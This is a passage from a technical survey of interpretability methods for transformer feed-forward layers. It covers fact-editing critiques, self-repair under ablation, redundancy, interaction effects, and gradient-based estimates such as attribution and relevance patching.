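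Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. They state the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, causal tracing is still informative about where a normal run carries factual information, but a successful edit doesn't confirm that location. The argument challenges the use of ROME as evidence for storage more than it challenges the tracing results. It doesn't challenge the weaker finding, which they accept, that edits work better at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

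*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) goes further and rejects the idea that MLPs store knowledge. The thesis in the title holds that models recall facts from MLP weights as from a key-value memory, and that small sets of neurons express particular facts. Niu and colleagues applied the method for finding such neurons to grammar. In BERT, an earlier language model, they found one neuron that responded to plural determiners such as "these" and another that responded to singular ones. Switching them off shifted the probabilities in the expected direction but rarely changed the model's choice. On one test of agreement, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%.

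The plural neuron also affected words like "scattered", which often precede plural nouns but don't require them. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, not a grammatical rule. When they ran causal tracing, they didn't see the division between early MLPs and late attention on grammatical prompts or on many factual ones.

One objection to editing is that the changes are too shallow. After ROME changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still generated text stating that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit changed the model's answer for whom to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, its answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist.

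Some of this follows from how ROME works. It computes the key from the particular words used for the subject, so a synonym produces a different key and may miss the edit. Meng and colleagues themselves noted that a fact and its reverse need separate edits, which they take to mean that the model stores the two directions separately. If so, the failure of symmetry shows that an MLP's association is narrower than what people mean by knowing a fact, but not that the association is stored elsewhere. Elhelo and colleagues later found format-specific sets of neurons, which support the same distinction.

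The two critical papers also disagree with each other. Hase and colleagues conclude that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues reply that the problem is looking only at MLPs, and expect that studying whole circuits, including attention, will give better control.

Moving weights between models tests storage more directly than moving activations. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models with one attention layer and one MLP on random sequences of 100 binary digits. These sequences have no structure to generalize from, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Halfway through training, they switched to a new set of sequences, and by the end the models had forgotten the original set.

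They then combined the final attention weights with the MLP weights saved just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the original sequences better than chance. The final model with its new MLP could no longer recall those sequences, so the old MLP weights must have contained information specific to them. Recall was only partial, perhaps because the final attention layer's output differed somewhat from the input the old MLP was trained on. The old attention weights may also have held some of the information. And a sequence of random digits is much simpler to store than a fact that a model can express in many different sentences.

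## Why the measured effect of removing a feed-forward layer can mislead

The most direct way to measure how much a model relies on an MLP is to remove it and see how much worse the output gets. This test can underestimate the MLP's importance, because later layers may compensate for the loss or another component may supply the same information. It can also overestimate that importance, because removing the MLP can damage the model in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. The measured effect can also depend on what else the experimenter has removed.

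### Self-repair

The total effect of removing a component includes the response of every later layer, while the direct effect is only what the component's own output vector adds to the answer's logit. To calculate the direct effect, the experimenter applies the prediction head to that vector, holding the final normalization scale at its value from the unmodified run. The total effect ought to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing the component also removes input that later layers might use.

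In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) instead found that the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last position, they replaced one attention or MLP output at a time with outputs from 15 other prompts.

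To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared each later layer's direct effect before and after the removal. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's logit than it had in the clean run. Some later MLPs had pushed that logit down in the clean run, an effect the researchers call erasure, and pushed it down less after the removal.

The measured effect of removing a component shrinks if a backup takes over or if a later layer had been cancelling part of the component's output, but only the backup makes the measurement misleading. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a late MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's net contribution to the clean output is 0.3, and removing the head correctly shows a drop of 0.3. If instead a dormant backup adds 0.7 once the head is gone, the drop is also 0.3, even though the head had been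 adding 1.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The pattern was most regular at layer 23, where the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance in the change. Almost all of that response came from MLPs erasing less, whereas after removals in early layers, attention contributed more than MLPs did. These figures come from removing attention layers. McGrath and colleagues also removed MLPs but give no comparable summary, so the 70% may not apply to MLPs.

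Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and measured the effect on general text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved when they removed the head.

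Some of this repair involves no other component at all. The final normalization divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the length of the stream's vector. Removing a head usually shortens that vector, so the new scale S′ is smaller and the normalization amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

For example, suppose the head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit drops by 0.21. The 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, but they regard the figure as rough.

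Neurons in the last MLP account for some of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of that layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But different neurons respond on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the largest repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens, so an experimenter can't identify the repairing neurons once and switch them off for every prompt.

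More recent models show a related pattern even with no layers removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2, so if the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Both attention and MLPs were involved. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

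Removing a layer in these models therefore probably also removes part of the next layer's correction, which would make the total effect smaller than the layer's own contribution. But this pattern can't be the whole explanation, because it is absent in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda did find self-repair. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) cites what may be more direct evidence, work by Gong and colleagues showing that dormant backup components distort ablation scores.

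The remedy is to measure the drop twice, once letting later components change in response to the removal and once holding them and the normalization scale at their values from the unmodified run. The first measurement shows how well the model performs without the MLP, and the second shows what the MLP adds directly to the output. Neither isolates what later layers normally build from the MLP's output, because freezing those layers blocks their normal use of that output as well as any compensation for its loss. Path patching can test a particular later component, but the experimenter has to suspect that component first.

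Imperfect repair is less of a problem when the aim is only to find which components belong to a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually have far larger effects than the others, so their effects can stand out even when substantially reduced. Components near the threshold for inclusion are more likely to be misclassified.

### Redundant causes

Redundancy differs from self-repair in that no component needs to respond to the removal, because two components were each already doing enough. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination, a term from philosophy, and gives a standard example: two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Taking away one rock changes nothing, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause.

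Two artificial pairs of neurons show how redundancy and self-repair differ. Let u be 1 when the input calls for the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't.

- *Redundant pair.* Both neurons output u, and the result is their sum, capped at 1.
- *Backup pair.* The first neuron outputs u and the second outputs ReLU(u − first neuron), so it activates only when the first is silent. The result is their sum.

| Run | Redundant pair | Backup pair |
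|---|---|---|
| Clean run, u = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First neuron removed | 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron removed | 1 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |
| First removed, second frozen at its clean value | 1 | 0 |
| u = 0, first neuron set to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing one neuron has no measured effect if a second neuron is a backup that activates when the first is removed, or if the two are redundant and both already active. Holding the second neuron at its original activation while removing the first exposes the backup, but it can't reveal redundancy, because the second redundant neuron was already active. Removing both neurons, or activating one on an input where neither is normally active, reveals a contribution in both cases.

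Mueller writes that single removals would find the first neuron of a backup pair and miss the second. This is true if the backup is partial, as it usually is in language models. If the second neuron restored only 0.7 of the output, removing the first would lower the output by 0.3, while removing the second would have no effect. With a complete backup, both neurons would look irrelevant.

Mueller recommends activating components as well as removing them, and testing sets of components together. Testing every set is impossible in a large model, so a researcher might start with the most promising component and add others one at a time. If components are exactly redundant, removing any one of them has no effect, so the search has no place to start. Varied prompts can help, since two neurons that respond alike to questions about countries may respond differently to other questions.

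It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated exact simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing any one component has a measurable effect. The later MLPs in GPT-2 small are not a clear example. They mattered on the name task mainly when removed together, but self-repair or general damage could also explain that result.

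The choice of output measure can make additive contributions look redundant. Suppose two MLPs each add 4 to the logit difference between the right answer and the only alternative, for a total of 8. Removing one MLP halves the logit difference but lowers the right answer's probability only from 0.9997 to 0.982, which makes each MLP seem nearly irrelevant if probability is the measure. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.5.

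Mueller also warns that A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives by ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. The same can happen in a network. Suppose an early MLP activates two later neurons, one of which adds 2 to the answer's logit while the other subtracts 2. Removing the first neuron lowers the logit by 2, but removing the early MLP leaves the logit unchanged.

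An experimenter can detect such a link by measuring the early MLP's effect on the later neuron as well as on the output. Mueller did this with a component of Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists. An earlier search had found nothing upstream of this component because the search kept only components that changed the final prediction. Mueller measured effects on the component's own activation and found a chain that first detects individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. This approach also finds components that matter little to the behaviour, such as one that responded to numbered citations.

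### Interactions when several components are removed

Removing two components can do less damage than the sum of their separate effects, or even less than removing one of them alone. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Look Before You Leap*, while looking for layers that contribute to factual answers. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly and set the MLP outputs, the attention outputs, or both to zero in seven neighbouring layers. Removing the MLPs lowered the answer's log-probability by 9.588, removing attention lowered it by 3.859, and removing both lowered it by 8.437.

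If the effects were additive, the joint fall would be about 13.4. The actual fall is 5.0 smaller, and is also smaller than the fall for the MLPs alone. Ryu and colleagues conclude that the effects aren't simply additive and leave the relationship between the two for later work.

One possible explanation is that the score is already near a floor. After a fall of 9.6, assuming natural logarithms, the answer's average log-probability is at best −9.6. A uniform guess among 100,000 tokens would score −11.5, so there may be little room to fall further. Another possibility is that attention does harm once the MLPs are gone, by moving vectors that the missing MLPs would have processed. Removing attention as well would then prevent some of the damage. Neither explanation would imply that attention is unimportant in the intact model. Shrinking the outputs instead of removing them would help to test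 for a floor, since a milder intervention leaves room for further damage.

Removing the selected MLPs had almost no effect on predictions of function words, such as "the" and "of", but a large effect on predictions of answers, names and numbers. This suggests that the model did not break down completely. However, function words are often easy to predict from the words next to them, even for a damaged model. A stricter control would use content words that are as hard to predict as the answers, names and numbers but don't depend on factual knowledge.

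Khemais measured the interaction between an attention head and an MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the name task. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, divided by the sum of the separate effects' sizes. This ratio was between 0.066 and 0.327 in the three examples where it applied. The same formula gives 0.37 for Ryu and colleagues' figures, but their intervention removed seven layers at a time.

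An interaction can also involve components in distant layers. In five four-layer models trained on a small artificial task, Khemais separated interactions within a layer from interactions between layers. For sets of components spanning at least two layers, the median size was 0.31 logits within layers and 0.59 between them. The median total was only 0.30 logits because the two often partly cancelled. An experimenter who tests an MLP only together with its own layer's attention may therefore misjudge how the MLP behaves when other layers change too.

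Measuring an interaction between two components takes four runs: one with both intact, one with only the first removed, one with only the second removed, and one with both removed. Logits are a better measure than probabilities, because probabilities are confined between 0 and 1, which can make components appear to interact when they don't.

### Why patching and ablation disagree

Khemais also compared two interventions on the same sets of components. For each of five pairs of names, Khemais searched for up to six heads or MLPs whose clean outputs would restore the right answer in a corrupted run, then set those components to zero in the clean run and measured the damage. The table gives the absolute difference between the two effects, along with the interaction described above.

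| Names in the prompt | Share restored by patching | Gap between patching and ablation | Interaction between a head and an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.327 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.066 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | No MLP in the set |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | No MLP in the set |

The gap appears in all five examples, but it need not come from an interaction. Even in a purely additive model, patching and ablation measure different quantities. Suppose a component adds α_A to the result on the clean prompt and α_B on the corrupted one. Then:

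effect of patching its clean output into the corrupted run = α_A − α_B

loss from zeroing it in the clean run = α_A

A component's ablation effect doesn't limit the size of its patching effect, or vice versa. A component that adds 10 on the clean prompt and 9 on the corrupted one has an ablation effect of 10 and a patching effect of 1. If it adds 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, the ablation effect is 1 and the patching effect is 2.

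If an MLP's output depends mostly on the token at its own position, patching may change that output very little, because the token is often the same in both prompts. The MLP can therefore have a large ablation effect and a small patching effect without any self-repair or redundancy.

Five examples of one task in one model aren't enough to tell how large the gap usually is. The smallest and largest gaps, 0.224 and 0.852, come from sets containing only attention heads, so that range is weak evidence about MLPs. The three sets that include an MLP have gaps of 0.489 to 0.678.

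### Activations the model never produces

The measured effect can also be too large, because later layers may respond erratically to a combination of activations that no input would produce. Li and Janson call this spoofing.

Zeroing the first MLP can be particularly misleading because every later layer was trained with that MLP's output in the residual stream. Removing it changes the input to the rest of the network, including parts unrelated to the task. This would explain why it has such a large effect on GPT-2 whatever the task. Ryu and colleagues similarly left layers 0 to 7 out of their search because they expected early layers to do general language processing, which could have been mistaken for factual recall.

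Zeroing can also make a useful component look harmful. Rushing and Nanda give an example from the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalization could change in response to the removal. Zeroing a head sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it. Without the head, the residual stream was shorter, so the normalization scaled up the other contributions, which raised the logit by more than the head had added.

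Other replacement values reduce the problem without removing it. A mean can be a value that never occurs. In an example of Nanda's that Mueller repeats, the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre. An output taken from another prompt is natural, but it may never occur alongside the other activations in the current run. McGrath and colleagues consider replacing an output with one from another prompt the most principled of the usual options, and recommend averaging the effects over many replacements because single ones gave noisy results.

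Masking attention can mislead in the same way, because it shifts weight to other tokens and can produce a mixture that later MLPs have never processed. Masking the first token therefore calls for as much caution as removing the first MLP. Later heads may also respond to the altered residual stream and compensate for the change, which is called self-repair. A useful check, which cozyfractal used, is to keep the attention weights and replace only what the source token supplies. If the effect largely disappears under this check, the redistribution of weight probably caused much of it.

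### Controls for removals and masks

Removing random components shows how much damage a comparable disturbance does. When the target is a set of neurons, the random set should come from the same layers, and removing it should change the residual stream by the same amount. Matching only the number of neurons is too weak a control, because many random neurons are inactive on a given input and removing them does nothing.

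A layer has only one MLP, so an experimenter who ablates it can't ablate a random other MLP in the same layer as a control. The experimenter can instead take the difference between that MLP's outputs on two unrelated prompts, rescale it to the size of the change the ablation caused, and add it to the residual stream at the same place. For an attention mask, the control is to block another source of similar length and attention weight in the same layers, similar to the controls Khan and colleagues used in Laya.

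Trying several replacement values tests whether the effect depends on the value chosen. If zero, the mean and outputs from other prompts all produce a similar drop, missing information is a plausible cause. If only zero produces the drop, the cause is probably the zero itself. Similar drops are not conclusive evidence of missing information, because all three replacements can create unnatural combinations of activations. The experimenter should also measure predictions unrelated to the behaviour, since an intervention that harms them just as much has probably caused general damage.

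Joint ablations need their own control, because any two large removals may appear to interact if the first has already reduced performance almost to its minimum. If a researcher removes an MLP together with an attention head suspected of duplicating its function, removing the same MLP with a random head of similar size gives a baseline. Only damage beyond that baseline is evidence of redundancy.

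### What a null result and a large result support

If removing an MLP has no measurable effect, then the predictions tested did not require its normal output, by the measure used, when the rest of the model could adjust. Concluding that the MLP takes no part in the behaviour requires further evidence. Later layers should contribute the same amounts before and after the removal, which makes self-repair unlikely. Inserting the MLP's usual output into a run on an input that does not normally produce it should not cause the behaviour. Removing the MLP along with other plausible contributors should do no more damage than removing those contributors alone. Even then, the conclusion covers only the inputs and combinations tested.

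A large effect shows only that replacing the MLP's output with this particular value harmed the prediction. If several replacement values have similar effects, matched controls do much less damage, and unrelated predictions stay intact, it is reasonable to conclude that the MLP supplies something the behaviour depends on. As with patching, that still doesn't show that the MLP computes or stores the answer.

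The size of the drop after removing an MLP does not measure the MLP's share of the behaviour. Researchers also cannot compare it directly with the effect of an attention mask, because later layers may compensate for one intervention more than the other.

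## Estimating effects through the nonlinearity with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation it tests. That is manageable for a few dozen whole MLPs but not for single neurons, because each neuron has its own activation at every position. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, has 80 layers with 32,768 neurons each. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the number of neuron activations is

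80 × 32,768 × 1,024 ≈ 2.7 billion

At 100 runs a second, patching each of them once for a single pair of prompts would take about ten months. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use this count in *AtP* to argue for using little compute to estimate all the effects, then patching only the neurons with the largest estimates.

### A first-order estimate

The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, assumes that this rate stays constant over the whole change from the clean value to the corrupted one. With n for the activation and L for the output measure:

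L(n := n_corrupted) − L(clean) ≈ (n_corrupted − n_clean) · ∂L/∂n

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the clean run. The method takes two forward passes, one on each input, to store the activations, and one backward pass to compute the gradients for every activation. The number of passes therefore doesn't grow with the number of neurons.

In the earlier two-neuron example, p = 1 and the output is p + s + 4·ReLU(p + s − 1.5) + ReLU(p). While neuron A is active, the gradient of the output with respect to s is 5, of which 1 comes from the direct path and 4 from the path through the neuron. The table compares estimates from the clean run (s = 1) with the true drop in the output when each quantity takes its value from the masked run (s = 0).

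| Quantity changed | Clean value | Masked value | Gradient in the clean run | Estimated drop | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal s | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Input to neuron A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Activation of neuron A | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole MLP output | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last two estimates are exact because only a sum follows those quantities. The first two are too large because the change still has to pass through neuron A's threshold. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues measure each neuron after its activation function, which improves the estimate without changing the result of real patching. In a deep network, this avoids only the neuron's own nonlinearity. A change in an early neuron still passes through the attention and MLPs of every later layer, so its estimate can be wrong in the same way as the estimate for s.

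### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, replaces the single gradient with its average over a path between the two values. As s rises from 0 to 1 in the example, the gradient is 1 until s reaches 0.5 and 5 after that:

(1 − 0) × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5) = 3

This matches the true effect, as it must when only one quantity changes, because integrating a function's slope recovers its total change. When several inputs change together, their credits still sum to the total change, a property called completeness. But an input's credit can still differ from the effect of changing that input alone.

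In practice, a program averages the gradient over a few points, which takes several passes and introduces some error. Five evenly spaced points from s = 0.2 to s = 1 give an average of 3.4, because three of the five lie above the threshold.

### Thresholds, saturation and cancellation

The clean-run gradient overestimates the effect of s because it extends the slope of 5 past the point where neuron A switches off. The masked-run gradient is only 1 because neuron A is inactive there, so an estimate from that run misses the neuron's contribution. Overestimates do little harm if the experimenter then patches the top candidates, since patching reveals the error, but an underestimate can keep an important neuron off the list of candidates.

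An inactive ReLU is an extreme case of saturation, where a function is so flat at the current value that its slope can't reliably estimate the effect of a large change. Softmax also saturates. If a head divides its attention between two positions and one score exceeds the other by 5, the higher-scoring position gets a weight of 0.993. Lowering its score by 10 reduces the weight to 0.007, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.07.

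Cancellation can hide an effect even when the gradient approximation is nearly right. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the output directly and later layers respond by subtracting 9, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the later layers' response by 11%, the estimated total effect is about 0. The erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in late MLPs can lead to this error.

### What AtP\* corrects

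Kramár and colleagues made two changes to attribution patching and named the result AtP\*. The first deals with saturated attention. When the patched quantity is a query or a key, AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes.

The second change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, which is equivalent to freezing the layer at its clean output. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. If the model in the example above has 21 layers and a single later layer does all the subtracting, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10 and blocking any other gives 0. GradDrop divides the sum by 20 instead of 21, because blocking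 the neuron's own layer removes its whole effect. The result is 0.5, which is inaccurate but may be large enough to put the neuron on the list for patching.

Neither change corrects for the thresholds in MLPs. If a later neuron is inactive in the clean run and would switch on after the patch, AtP\* still assigns no effect to that route. Kramár and colleagues propose a correction for estimates of single connections. It uses the gradient to predict the change in the receiving neuron's input, then recomputes the neuron's activation exactly. For the connection from attention to neuron A, the input falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the activation falls from 0.5 to 0, and the estimated drop is 2, which is correct. The correction adds almost no computation when the receivers are single neurons, but a great deal when the receiver is a whole MLP.

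They tested neurons in four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One pair of prompts asked for the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, another consisted of unrelated text, and a set of 100 pairs required a choice between "a" and "an". They counted the forward passes each method needed to estimate the effects and then patch neurons, from the largest estimate to the smallest, until it had found all the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried, including patching neurons in random groups, and was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated text.

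On the Barcelona prompts in the 12-billion-parameter model, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the most important neurons that the plain method had missed. For three of these neurons, the ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The two high ratios fit the cancellation explanation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

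Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain method for neurons tested over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging makes GradDrop less useful. They also suggest checking for missed neurons by setting aside those with the highest estimates, patching random subsets of the rest, and calculating an upper limit on the effect that any remaining neuron could have.

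This is good evidence for using gradients to decide which neurons to patch, but the team evaluated only the ranking, not the size of the estimates. They also used ordinary activation patching as the standard, so a neuron will rank low if later layers compensate for its loss, even if the estimate is perfect. And the Pythia models have plain MLPs, whereas many current models have gated ones.

### Credit inside a gated MLP

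A neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two numbers, g from the gate and u from the up projection. There is no single correct way to divide credit for the product between the earlier components that contributed to g and u. For example, attention may have supplied most of the gate's input and the local token most of u. Patching the neuron's activation avoids this problem because it replaces the whole product.

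Suppose g = 2 and u = 3 in the clean run, and both are 1 in the corrupted run. The neuron's activation is then 6 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, a difference of 5.

| Way of assigning credit | Credit to g | Credit to u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore g first, then u | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Restore u first, then g | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of the two orders | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Clean-run gradient × difference | 3 | 4 | 7 |
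| Half the clean-run gradient × difference | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

Of the difference of 5, 2 arises only because both factors changed. Restoring the factors one at a time credits this 2 to the factor restored last. Averaging over both orders, or using integrated gradients along a straight path, splits it equally between the factors. The gradient from the clean run counts it twice, once for each factor.

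Halving the gradient makes sense when the comparison is with zero. Multiplying each factor by its own gradient gives 6 for g and 6 for u, which add up to twice the actual activation, so halving corrects the sum. But patching compares two runs in which the factors are usually not zero, and the halved credits no longer add up to the difference between the runs. In this example, they fall short by 1.5.

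### Relevance propagation in place of the gradient

The half rule comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass a network's output backward and divide it among the inputs at every step, using rules designed to keep the total constant. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined it with attribution patching. Relevance patching keeps the difference in activations but multiplies it by a propagation coefficient instead of the gradient:

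estimated effect = (n_corrupted − n_clean) · ρ

A program can compute ρ with an ordinary backward pass by treating some quantities as constants. For layer normalization, it holds the scale constant. The GELU activation function multiplies its input x by a number Φ(x) between 0 and 1. The program holds Φ(x) constant, so it multiplies the gradient by GELU(x)/x. In a gated MLP, it halves the gradient through the product. This takes as much compute as attribution patching.

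Replacing the gradient of GELU with GELU(x)/x helps where the function is flat. At x = −0.75, the gradient is almost exactly 0, whereas GELU(x)/x is 0.23. If the input rises to 1, the activation rises by 1.01. The gradient predicts almost no change, while GELU(x)/x predicts a rise of 0.40, which is too low but large enough to notice.

In the example with neuron A, the rule still estimates the effect of s as 5, because an active ReLU returns its input unchanged, so the ratio of output to input is 1, the same as the gradient. Relevance patching handles smooth activation functions and normalization better than attribution patching does, but neither method can detect a threshold that lies between the input values in the two runs.

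Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of name-task prompts in which the two names swapped roles. The table gives the correlations for MLP outputs.

| Model | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
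| Qwen2-0.5B (gated) | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Gemma2-2B (gated) | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B (gated) | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The poor results for attribution patching are consistent with the good ones for neurons in Pythia, because replacing a whole MLP output is a much larger change than replacing one neuron. Kramár and colleagues had warned that the estimate might be unreliable for whole layers. Attribution patching is known to have trouble with the first MLP in GPT-2 small, which has an unusually large effect on most tasks, so an error there can lower the overall correlation. For attention outputs, attribution patching already did well in most models, and in GPT-2 small it did slightly better than relevance patching (0.979 against 0.962).

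Relevance patching agrees least with real patching in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Gating alone can't explain this, because the two smaller gated models reach correlations of 0.95 or more. Agreement was also weak for Qwen2-7B's attention outputs and residual stream, so the cause may lie outside its MLPs. A single task can't show whether size is the reason, but it would be risky to assume that GPT-2's correlation of 0.99 holds in a large model.

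Correlation is also unaffected by errors that scale all the estimates equally, so it would be the same if the half rule made every estimate 30% too small. The results therefore support using relevance patching to compare MLPs more than to measure how much each one contributes.

Jafari and colleagues' second experiment tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Relevance patching took less compute than ten-step integrated gradients, and the circuits it found accounted for the model's behaviour about as well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also scores components with relevance patching, including the half rule for gated MLPs, but computes the coefficients in the corrupted run. In the gate example, that would lower the summed credit from 3.5 to 1.5, so changing the run can affect the scores as much as changing the rule.

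### Extending attention maps through the MLP

An attention map shows how much each position contributes to every other position in a layer. It normally covers only the steps up to the attention output, although the MLP can change these contributions. If the vector at one position mixes information from five tokens, the MLP may amplify the part from one token and suppress the rest. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, extended the map to include the MLP's effect.

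They first split each neuron's input into contributions x_1, x_2 and so on, one from each token, which is possible because everything between the attention weights and the activation function is a sum. They then divide the neuron's activation among the tokens with integrated gradients, starting from zero. Since the activation function σ depends only on the sum S of the contributions, the integral reduces to

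share of token j = x_j · σ(S) / S

The second MLP matrix turns each token's share into an output vector, and the length of that vector is the token's entry in the new map. The calculation needs only a forward pass.

The ratio σ(S)/S is the same coefficient that relevance patching uses for GELU. If a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one token and −2 from another, the shares are 3 and −2, which add up to the activation of 1. If the second token contributed −4 instead, the neuron would be inactive and both shares would be 0, even though masking that token would activate the neuron. The shares therefore describe how the tokens make up the activation, but not how it would change if a token were masked. Integrated gradients gave the true effect of s earlier because the path ran between the two runs being compared, whereas here it starts from an input of zero.

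Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to 11 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which read text in both directions, and to small versions of GPT-2 and OPT. They measured the MLP's change to a map as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after the MLP. On Wikipedia text, the change averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The largest increases were often between parts of the same word or between words of a fixed expression. The increases correlated only weakly, at 0.06 to 0.14, with how often the two tokens occur together in text. One researcher assigned linguistic categories by hand to the top 50 pairs in each layer, so the categories are tentative.

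The residual connection and layer normalization then reversed much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the MLP through the residual stream was more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so adding the two moved the map back towards its earlier state. The MLP outputs also had unusually large values in a few dimensions, which the normalization weights tended to shrink. When the team ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest weights, the average change due to the MLP fell by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and almost to zero in GPT-2, at 0.02.

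Kobayashi and colleagues take this as a sign of redundant processing. That is plausible for BERT, where normalization rescales the residual stream itself. In GPT-2, normalization changes only what the next sublayer receives, and the MLP's full output stays in the stream for later layers to use. The maps also measure vector length, and a short vector can have a large effect on a prediction if it points in the right direction. So the finding doesn't show that removing these MLPs would be harmless.

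### Tracing credit through keys and values

An extended attention map covers only one layer. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces credit from the prediction back through all the layers to the input tokens, also without interventions or gradients. Its method, UNPACK, builds on the key-value description of MLPs and treats attention as the same kind of lookup.

The procedure starts with each component's contribution to the answer's logit. For an MLP, it divides that contribution among the neurons according to how much each one added. It then divides each neuron's credit among the earlier components in proportion to their contributions to the neuron's input. It repeats these steps from those components until all the credit has reached the token embeddings. After the first step back, it divides credit among neurons by their activations alone, because there is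 no longer a direct link to the answer's logit.

In the worked example, proportional division can treat the threshold as a separate contribution. Neuron A has a credit of 2 and an input of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so p and s each receive 1/0.5 × 2 = 4, and the threshold receives −6. The direct contribution brings the total for s to 5, the same as the clean-run gradient. Proportional division therefore has the same problem near a threshold, and credits can grow very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Chen and colleagues limit this by keeping the divisor from becoming too small.

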